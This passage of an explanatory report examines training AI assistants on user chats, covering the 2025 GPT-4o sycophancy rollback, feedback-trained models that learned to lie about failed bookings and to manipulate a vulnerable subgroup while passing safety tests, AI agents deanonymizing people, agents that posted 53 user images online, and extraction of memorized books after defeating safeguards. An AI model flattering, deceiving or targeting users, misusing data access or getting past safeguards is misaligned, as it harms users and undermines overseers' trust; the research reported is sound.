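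### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has used thumbs data in a model with hundreds of millions of users, and once had to withdraw the resulting update. It released the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

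The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user with no savings plans to quit their job, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The total reward is the main reward plus the thumbs reward multiplied by its weight.

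| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total with a thumbs weight of 0.3 | Total with a thumbs weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.18 |

In the last column, the main reward is still higher for the honest answer, but training would now make the flattering answer more common.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results of its standard tests of ability and behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

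The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers, and patterns of use, and it had trained the new model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a user's message, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

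OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it attributed the problem to the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. OpenAI published no results for a version without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward. The explanation is plausible, since Han and colleagues saw a similar change in tone when they varied only the weight on hearts.

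### Manipulation in experiments with simulated users

Researchers had described a more serious form of this problem the year before. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-style ratings from simulated users, whose part other language models played. The model began with almost entirely harmless behaviour. The researchers created four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

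- users in a therapy-like chat wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs;
- users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed, and they couldn't see the error;
- users were unsure whether to try something harmful and would enjoy it at first;
- users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions.

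In a further experiment on the therapy-like chats, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Even such a small group is enough because the model scores higher by treating it differently. If 98 users in 100 reward good advice and 2 reward only harmful encouragement, a model that always gives good advice scores 98, one that always gives harmful encouragement scores 2, and one that tells the two groups apart scores 100.

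Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the targeted behaviour, because they don't contain the cues that trigger it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of feedback.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harm, and they call one of the four situations unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

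*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The paper also found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

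*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy, or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user then sends unchanged. The most common severe risk was distortion of the user's view of reality, found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

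Among a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". In most cases the researchers could measure only the potential for harm, and people who rate chats may differ from those who don't. The study is evidence that some real users reward the kind of answer that Williams and colleagues had to simulate, though it doesn't show that Claude singles out vulnerable users.

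### Whether satisfied users show that a model is better

The argument for training on user feedback is that the people who use an assistant know best what they want from it. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The people who give feedback want the same things as other users.
2. They can tell a good answer from a bad one.
3. What pleases them now also benefits them later.
4. Training for better feedback gives users more of what they liked.

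If all four hold, a model with better ratings is a better model.

Users who give feedback are not typical of all users. Hearts on Meta's assistant are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the models trained on hearts gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People with practical requests, such as a firm letter to a landlord, have little influence on such a model. Han and colleagues also treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, even if the user was satisfied but never presses hearts. In the LMSYS conversations, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts behind praised answers came from people who were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it when it did.

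Users can judge some things well and others poorly. Dana knows better than any paid reviewer whether a letter sounds like her, and a programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs. But a traveller who can't see that a booking failed will reward an assistant for saying it succeeded, and Dana may be no better than a paid reviewer at checking a point of law.

The difference between what pleases users now and what helps them later is clearest in personal advice. If Dana is furious with her landlord, she may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that tells her to stop paying rent, then find out months later that she could lose the flat. Measuring whether users come back doesn't solve this problem, because the participants who received sycophantic answers were also more willing to use the model again.

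The fourth premise fails when training picks up something that merely accompanied a good experience, as with Meta's goodbyes. Training can also exaggerate a preference for flattery, as it can for long answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses what happens when a developer has a model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose one answer in ten is flattering, and the reward model always scores a flattering answer highest. The chosen answer will then be flattering 10% of the time if the model writes one answer, 34% if it writes four, and 81% if it writes sixteen. A real reward model wouldn't be so consistent, but even a weaker bias grows as the developer chooses from more answers.

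The argument is strongest for complaints about mistakes that a user can see. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. Using it to find bad answers, and then having someone work out what was wrong with them, avoids most of these problems, while rewarding a model directly for approval does not.

### Remedies and their results

The simplest remedy is to give user feedback less weight. Meta's moderate version lost little helpfulness and didn't get stuck saying goodbye, but it gained only about a third as many extra hearts as the aggressive version. Han and colleagues suggest counting the reward for hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. They had not yet tried this.

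Filtering the data can make a large difference. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on revised answers without checking their quality, it improved by 2.5 points in the tests based on users' tastes. When they first used reward models to remove poor examples, it improved by 23.4 points.

Filters work less well against manipulation. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead. Using examples of safe behaviour for up to 75% of the training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought it had worked.

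The bias can remain even when an AI judge replaces users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested written scoring criteria that asked for supportive or courteous answers. Training on criteria that treated support as agreeing with users and not correcting them could make a model more sycophantic.

After releasing the April 2025 GPT-4o update despite a warning from its testers, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial users like the model. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should optimise models for users' well-being. That would require a way to measure well-being other than asking users to rate a chat when it ends.

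In *RLHS* (2025), people or AI judges rate a piece of advice only after seeing a simulation of what would happen if the user followed it. Someone judging Dana's first draft would see her paying the higher rent from next month, and would probably no longer rate the letter highly for its politeness. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way gave more useful advice than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The researchers caution that a simple simulation may not be enough when a decision has long-term consequences.

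## Removing identities, and what a model can still reveal

A provider needs Dana's words to learn from her correction about the June date, but it doesn't need her name. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they separate chats from users' accounts at some stage, but whether anyone could still identify the user depends largely on what the user wrote.

### Unlinking, masking and anonymity

Unlinking a chat removes the account details stored with it but leaves the text unchanged. Masking replaces names, phone numbers and similar details in the text with placeholders. These steps may or may not make the chat anonymous. A chat is anonymous if nobody could reasonably work out who wrote it, even by combining it with other information. This is roughly the test in European data protection law.

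OpenAI (2025) lists unlinking and masking as separate steps. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI promises to work on removing personal identifiers from training sets only "wherever possible".

Suppose a user named Tom writes that he drives the school bus in a former mining town of 3,000 people. He has just been diagnosed with an illness that affects one person in 100,000, and he asks whether he can keep driving. He doesn't name himself, the town or his employer.

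Unlinking leaves all of this in place. Masking changes almost nothing, because the chat contains no names or numbers of the kind a filter detects. But the chat isn't anonymous, because Tom is almost certainly the only person who fits all its details. If his country has 60 million people, about 600 have the illness. If one person in 100 lives in a town like his, that leaves six, and if one in 500 drives a school bus, the expected number of other people who fit is about 0.01.

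A stranger with no list of patients to search may not be able to find him, but a parent at the bus stop who has heard that he is ill could recognize him without one.

### How Privacy Filter works

OpenAI's masking tool is called Privacy Filter. In April 2026, the company published a version that anyone can download, and it says it uses an adapted version itself. OpenAI (2026) describes the public version in a model card, a technical description of a model.

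Privacy Filter began as a small language model that predicted the next token. OpenAI then retrained it to label text instead of writing it. It has eight categories: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It processes a text as follows:

1. It takes in the whole text at once. In each of its layers, it can use the 128 tokens before and after a token to judge what that token is.
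2. For each token, it estimates the probability of 33 labels. One means "nothing private". The other 32 combine the eight categories with four positions: the beginning, middle or end of a private passage, or a passage of a single token.
3. It picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the text as a whole. This rules out impossible results, such as a phone number that ends before it has begun.
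4. Other software masks the passages it has found, or sends them to a person to check.

The filter might mask something useful along with the personal details in Dana's letter. In the example OpenAI published with the tool, the filter masks a product's launch date. If it also masked the June date in Dana's letter, the chat would lose the fact that made her correction worth learning from.

### What the filter misses

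On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of invented texts, Privacy Filter found 98% of the private details (its recall), and 94% of what it marked was really private (its precision).

OpenAI raised the precision to 97% by correcting the test. A language model reviewed passages that the filter had marked but the test's creators had not, and classified about 10,000 of them as private. People checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with all of them. OpenAI also tried to correct possible errors among passages that the test listed as private but the filter had not marked. It stopped because the language model's classifications matched people's only 85% of the time. The higher figure is therefore reasonable, but the corrections OpenAI made could only raise the filter's score.

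The filter did much worse on short invented snippets in which OpenAI varied the context. For example, a phone number might appear before or after the words "This is my home landline number", or on its own.

| Kind of detail | Recall with no clue | Recall with a clue before | Recall with a clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| Names | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Private web addresses | 84% | 94% | 87% |
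| Account numbers | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 36% | 71% | 42% |
| Phone numbers | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Dates | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Addresses | 21% | 41% | 37% |
| All | 58% | 86% | 71% |

Most people give some context when they mention a phone number, so the first column is close to a worst case. But a letterhead often shows an address without a label, and the filter missed more than half of the addresses even when a clue came before them. Recall was also only 67% when the writer spelled out digits as words, and 63% when the personal detail contained odd spaces.

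*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the public version of the filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages. Scores combine precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The filter averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names. It outperformed Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, on every personal-information dataset where Uppala compared the two. On invented medical consultations, the filter scored 0.46, while GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.70.

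These scores are probably too low. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, so masking a name together with the comma after it would count as a miss. Uppala's lowest scores, 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian, come from news and encyclopedia text, which contains the names of many public figures that the filter is meant to leave alone. In OpenAI's own tests on invented personal details, the filter's recall was 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian. Both sets of results still suggest that the filter protects people less well if they write in a language other than English.

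Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave Tom's chat unchanged, because none of the eight categories covers an illness, a job or a description of a town. OpenAI says it often keeps such context on purpose, and the chat is useful for training because of that context. OpenAI also says that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool".

### How often chats contain personal details

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a language model to classify the 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Half of the users had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

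Most of this information was the kind that masking leaves in place. Of the messages with personal information, 25% were about work or education, 19% about lifestyle and habits, 12% about mood or personality, and 4% about physical health. Personal identifiers and account credentials, the categories closest to what Privacy Filter targets, together made up about 4%, although some of the 11% about location may have included addresses.

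The researchers then removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and had a language model guess users' characteristics from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Country may have been fairly easy to guess, since Brazilians mostly wrote in Portuguese and some messages may still have mentioned places.

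The wrong guesses could also do harm. The model mistook half of the women for men, often because they had asked about technical subjects, and put no user over 45 in the right age group. If a company used such guesses to choose ads or job offers, some users would lose privacy and others would be treated as the wrong gender or age.

Researchers who want to publish chats face the same problem. WildChat's creators used software to mask names and email addresses, but later studies found sensitive data in the collection, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) considered releasing its participants' chats after anonymizing them. Addresses were easy to replace, but it was hard to anonymize passages like one about becoming an assistant professor in 2018 and starting a popular online course in 2020, because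 a search for the course could lead to the person.

### Identifying people from what they write

Until recently, working out who was behind an anonymous text took a person hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself with tools such as web search, can do it for $1 to $4 per person.

Researchers tested an AI agent on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what each user had written. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. The researchers also tested it on 33 interviews in which scientists had talked to an AI about their work. Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify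 nine scientists, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this uncertainty by inventing 822 interviews based on real people's public web pages, so they knew every correct answer. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Two of the five used models with downloadable weights, which people can run without a provider watching for misuse. When the six strongest set-ups with web search gave an answer with high stated confidence, it was right 89% to 97% of the time.

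Masking names offered little protection. In a sample of interviews that the models had identified, at least one model still succeeded on 85% after masking. Any single attacker would have a lower success rate, because an interview counts towards the 85% if any of several models identified it. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average accuracy. But it would also spoil Tom's chat for training, since his question about driving makes no sense if he has a different illness.

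Both studies chose people who are easier to find than most. One used Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn pages, and Wen and Li based their interviews on people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. When the same researchers examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Tom probably has no web page about his work, but one local news story about a sick bus driver might be enough to identify him.

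The provider has an advantage over outsiders because it also holds chats still linked to accounts. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could match anonymous chats to known users by comparing them with those users' earlier chats. In WildChat, the company could correctly match at least one chat for up to about 10% of known users. For people using coding assistants, the figure was 50% to 75%, but that test had only about 30 known users.

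At these settings, up to 10% of people the company did not know also received a false match. If 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers sent anonymous chats, the company might correctly match about 100 users and wrongly match about 100 strangers. A single match is too unreliable to count as proof, but the matches could give an investigator a list of people to look at. Rewriting the chats in a neutral style and masking identifiers made almost no difference.

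These results show that unlinking mostly protects users from people who have only the chat and little reason to investigate. They are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic tries to identify anyone.

### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites, which it called "not an appropriate use of this data". The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains models on user data, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that this was the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

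The images came from people who had not opted out of training. Before using the images, OpenAI removed account details and used a version of Privacy Filter to take out names, contact details and account numbers, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026).

It is unclear how much this protected the people concerned. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. Three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that anonymised data might still contain personal details. The public version of Privacy Filter works only on text, so it cannot mask a face in a photo. Most reports give the figure as 53 images, but the Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) noted that the 53 cases might refer to users, each with several images.

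OpenAI said it could not link the images back to user accounts. Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) pointed out that the company therefore could not identify the affected users or warn them directly. If one of the images was Dana's, she would have read about the leak in the news with no way of knowing it concerned her. The unlinking that protected her account details from a stranger who found the picture also prevented OpenAI from warning her.

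OpenAI might have found some owners by comparing the images with uploads still stored in people's accounts, but that would have undone the separation it had promised. A general notice to everyone whose data was eligible for training would have avoided this problem.

The images were at web addresses that the sites did not list publicly, so a stranger was unlikely to find them by accident, but anyone with an address could open it. OpenAI said it had worked with the hosting companies "to remove most of this content" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*). On 28 September, OpenAI was still trying to have the rest taken down.

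### What a model memorizes

The images leaked from a dataset, but a trained model can also leak, because it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction. Memorization means that the weights encode a particular passage, so the model gives it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to produce that passage.

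The usual test takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. The chance of this is the product of the probabilities of each token:

P(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, the chance is about one in 200, and at 50% it is practically zero. Small differences in the probability of each token therefore determine whether anyone can extract the passage.

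Repetition is the clearest cause of memorization. Each time a passage appears in training, the weights shift a little towards reproducing it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier research which found that larger models also memorize more, and that giving a model a longer opening from a passage makes the rest easier to extract.

Unusual passages are at risk for a different reason. A model can predict "I look forward to hearing from you" from millions of other letters without storing any one of them, but to predict Tom's combination of job, town and illness well, it has to store something specific to his chat. Early extraction studies recovered hundreds of exact passages, including rare and sensitive ones, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

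The greatest risk is a passage that is both unusual and repeated. If Tom asks about his illness once, his chat is a tiny part of the data. But if he pastes the same paragraph about himself into twenty chats, the model may train on it twenty times. A filter that removes only identical chats would miss the repetition, because the rest of each chat is different.

A model can give an answer that looks memorized but isn't. For example, a model that names a common surname and a plausible street may have invented both. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should also test the model on similar text that was not in its training data. If it does equally well on both kinds of text, it is guessing or copying from the prompt.

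### Why the stage of training matters

The later stages of training use far less data than pretraining, so a single chat like Tom's has more influence on the model. OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data, had 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for learning from preferences and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. Developers may also train a model on a small dataset several times, whereas pretraining might use Tom's chat only once.

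The training method also affects what the model can learn from the chat. In supervised fine-tuning, the model could learn to imitate a reviewer's rewrite that repeats Tom's details. In reinforcement learning, Tom's message is only the question, so the model should learn less about his exact words.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models can still repeat data from both stages. They generated a million texts with the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and searched its fine-tuning data for the closest match to each. Many of the texts were near copies. In one, the model reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. They found similar repetition in a second model trained with reinforcement learning. This is surprising if reinforcement learning teaches a model little about the questions,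 but some of the problems may also have appeared in pretraining.

A conventional character-by-character comparison scored the two maths problems at 0.70 for similarity, below the usual memorization threshold of 0.9. A comparison of meaning scored them at 0.99. The researchers estimate that matching characters would have missed at least nine-tenths of the repetition they found. This matters for chats because a paraphrase can be as revealing as a quotation. A model that wrote about a bus driver with Tom's illness in an old mining town would expose him even if it repeated none of his sentences.

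The experiment covered only models with published weights and data. Its method relied on control that users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude don't normally have, so it doesn't show that anyone could do the same with those services.

### Extraction from deployed models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover well-known books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel, with the settings that worked best for each model.

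| Model | Share of the book recovered almost word for word | Had to defeat the model's safeguards first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. The researchers told the companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

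The study shows that commercial safeguards don't reliably stop a model from reciting memorized text. It is much weaker evidence about chats. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, and the researchers knew the opening lines and could compare the result with the book. Someone trying to extract Tom's chat would be looking for text that probably appeared once in the training data, without knowing how it began or whether it was there at all. The companies have since replaced all four models.

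Neither of these extraction studies recovered a private conversation from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The risk for any one ordinary chat is probably very low, particularly if the provider has removed duplicates and masked identifiers. The risk is higher for text a user repeats often. A provider can't estimate these risks well without testing its own models on its own training data.

### Why deleting a chat leaves the model unchanged

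When Dana deletes a chat, the provider removes the record from storage, but a model trained on the chat contains no such record to delete. Training makes trillions of small adjustments to the model's weights, and those caused by her chat are mixed with all the others, so no single weight stands for her landlord's letter.

The most thorough remedy is for the company to remove the chat from the dataset and train a new model from the beginning. For GPT-6 Astra, that would mean processing more than 10 trillion tokens again to remove perhaps 2,000. If the company used the chat only in fine-tuning, it could start from the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages, which would take far less computation.

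No company could do even this for every deletion, but a company can leave deleted chats out of the next model it trains. To do that, it must know which chats in the dataset are Dana's. If it has already unlinked them from her account, it may be unable to find them, just as OpenAI could not find the owners of the 53 images. A company can avoid this problem by waiting until shortly before training to unlink chats, but they then stay tied to accounts for longer.

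OpenAI says it increasingly uses its own models to write training data for later models. Barbero and colleagues point out that if a model repeats parts of its training data, a second model trained on its output learns indirectly from the same data. Removing Dana's chat from the new dataset would still leave any near copy the old model had written.

### Unlearning

In unlearning, a developer tries to make an existing model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. In a simple version, the developer trains the model to be less likely to produce an unwanted passage, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. This takes far less computing power than retraining the model from scratch.

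The developer needs the passage itself to do this, so a user who wants a model to forget a chat would have to let the company keep the text until the work is finished, or send it in again. The company would also have to repeat the process for every model trained on the chat.

It is hard to check whether unlearning worked. The model may stop quoting Tom's message but still reveal his illness when asked in different words. Later training may also bring back something that unlearning had only suppressed. The only sure check is to compare the model with one that never trained on the chat, but training that second model is the expense the developer wanted to avoid. Unlearning too aggressively might also make the model worse at answering other drivers who have the same illness.

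A company can instead block certain answers with a filter, or train the model to refuse requests for private information, as OpenAI says it does. This can work quickly when someone reports a problem. But the memorized text stays in the weights, and people can sometimes get past such barriers, as the Harry Potter experiment showed.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much a model can depend on any one example. Let D be a dataset that includes Tom's chat, and D′ the same dataset without it. M is the training method, which involves some randomness, and S is any set of models that it might produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

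P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If both were 0, the model could learn nothing from the chat.

Suppose training without Tom's chat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that links his job and town to his illness. If ε is 1, including the chat can raise this to at most about 2.7 in 10,000, plus δ. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3 in 10, which is a weak guarantee. A company that says it uses differential privacy therefore tells users little about their protection unless it also gives the value of ε.

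To achieve this, developers usually work out how each example would change the weights, cap the size of that change and add random noise to the combined result. One unusual chat then can't change the model much, but the model can still learn a lesson that appears in thousands of chats, such as checking a letter for the end of a fixed term.

The cap and the noise make training slower and more expensive. They also usually make the model less capable, especially on rare subjects, because the method limits how much the model learns from rare examples. Tom would be better protected, but the model might give him a worse answer about his illness.

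The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If each chat counts as one and Tom has discussed his illness in twenty, an ε of 1 for each chat becomes 20 for all of them, which guarantees him almost nothing. To protect Tom across all his chats, the company must know which ones are his while it trains, so it can't remove every link between them beforehand.

A related method adds the randomness to the text instead of the training. Pham and colleagues note that rewriting text in this way can give provable protection, but that developers must balance privacy carefully against usefulness. A rewrite vague enough to hide Tom's identity might also leave out what is wrong with him.

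OpenAI's 2025 overview of its privacy measures does not mention differential privacy. Using it in training would only limit what people can learn about users from the finished model. Reviewers would still read the original chats, and agents with access to the dataset could still have posted the 53 images.

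## Whether default-on training has the user's consent

Suppose Dana has never opened her assistant's settings and has never heard of the training switch. The company states in its policies that it may train on her chats, and she hasn't objected. That isn't consent in the ordinary sense or under European law. Removing her name from a chat makes it safer to train on, but doesn't show that she agreed. Whether the company needs her consent depends partly on where she lives.

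### Notice, choice, consent and legitimate interest

A company gives users notice when it tells them what it does with their chats, and a choice when it lets them refuse. Consent requires the user to say yes. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and expressed through a clear action. Neither silence nor a pre-ticked box counts.

The GDPR also allows a company to use personal data without consent on the ground of legitimate interest. The company must weigh its interest in using the data against the interests of the person concerned. If the person objects, the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

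| | What the company has to do | If Dana does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | Tell her about the training | It may train on her chats |
| Notice and choice | Tell her and let her refuse | It may train on her chats |
| Consent | Ask her and get a yes | It may not train on her chats |
| Legitimate interest | Tell her, weigh the interests and deal with objections | It may train on her chats if the weighing comes out in its favour |

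In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained in its Opinion 28/2024 how this weighing applies to AI models. The company needs a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as making its assistant better at formal letters. It must also need Dana's letters for that purpose, which it doesn't if letters invented by its staff would work as well. And her interests must not outweigh the company's, which depends on how the training could affect her, what she could reasonably expect, and what the company does to protect her.

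The Board accepted that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, but left regulators to judge each case. It also warned that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean people can reasonably expect it. So what users know about training matters even when a company doesn't need their consent.

### The grounds the companies name

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives legitimate interest as the company's legal basis for training models on users' content. OpenAI counts the interests of "broader society" as well as its own. Google relies on the same legal basis when it uses Gemini chats to improve its models. Neither company claims that users have consented to this training, so training without Dana's consent is not by itself a breach of the GDPR.

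Google relies on consent to train on audio and Gemini Live recordings, but not to train on the transcripts. A voice can identify a person, which is a good reason to ask about the recording. But if Dana reads her landlord's letter aloud, the transcript contains the same address and dispute as the recording, so it's hard to see why only the recording should need her agreement.

Anthropic tells consumers that it trains on their chats if they allow it. A company can offer this choice while relying on legitimate interest rather than consent, as OpenAI does. Whether users consented depends on how Anthropic obtained their permission. Someone who switched the setting on took a clear action, but someone who accepted the 2025 terms with the setting already on may only have wanted to get back to Claude.

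In addition to a legitimate interest, a company needs explicit consent or another of the GDPR's special exceptions before it uses data about someone's health, religion or sexuality. Neither Google nor OpenAI names such an exception in its list of legal grounds for training on chats. Tom's question about driving with a rare illness is clearly health data, so the companies' legal position is weaker for his chat than for Dana's.

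### Whether the policies tell users enough

Notice is useful only if people can read it. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than policies for general software in 2019, and would take about 14 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. King and colleagues found that someone who wants to know how a company trains on chats often has to read several other documents too.

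The policies in force in 2025 had a median reading level of 15.7, equivalent to the last years of an American university degree. About three-quarters of the sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes", though vagueness had fallen slightly since 2023. Both measures are crude. The reading formula is based on word and sentence length, and a vague word may be accurate if the answer depends on a user's settings.

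*What Users Ask, Policies Miss* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference, compared 4,994 privacy concerns from Reddit discussions of five AI providers with the providers' latest policies and found 3,137 gaps. Half were failures of the policies, most often because a policy didn't address a particular AI feature. The other half came from users' distrust of the company or, mostly, their lack of awareness, which accounted for 40.7% of all the gaps.

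A clearer policy would therefore solve only part of the problem, because it wouldn't help people who never open it. The people in this study were worried enough about privacy to post about it, so other users may well know even less.

### Whether users know and choose

Two surveys asked British users directly about training. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed people who used a chat assistant at least weekly. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who used one at least monthly.

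| | Grosse and Ebert | Malki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 906 | 211 |
| Knew or had heard that companies may train on chats | 36% | 76% |
| Knew that they could opt out | 14% | 29% |
| Had opted out | – | 7% |

The surveys may differ so much on the first result because they asked about it differently. Malki and colleagues explained what training was and asked whether people had heard of a company using chats for it. But in both surveys, most people did not know they could opt out.

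Some users also misunderstood the setting. When Malki and colleagues showed people a mock-up of it, 36% thought opting out would remove what the model had already learned from their chats. Another 10% thought the company would keep training on their chats anyway.

The 7% is about the closest thing to a published opt-out rate, and it represents only 15 people. Providers could publish a far better figure, since they know how many accounts have training turned off.

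Malki and colleagues' figures suggest that the opt-out rate is low partly because people don't mind and partly because they don't know they can opt out. Of the 61 people who knew about the option, at most 15, or a quarter, had used it. If everyone else behaved the same way once they knew, the opt-out rate would rise from 7% to about 25%. In that case, about 18 in every 100 users are contributing chats that they would withhold if they knew how. The true figure may be lower, because people who already know about the setting probably care more about privacy than most.

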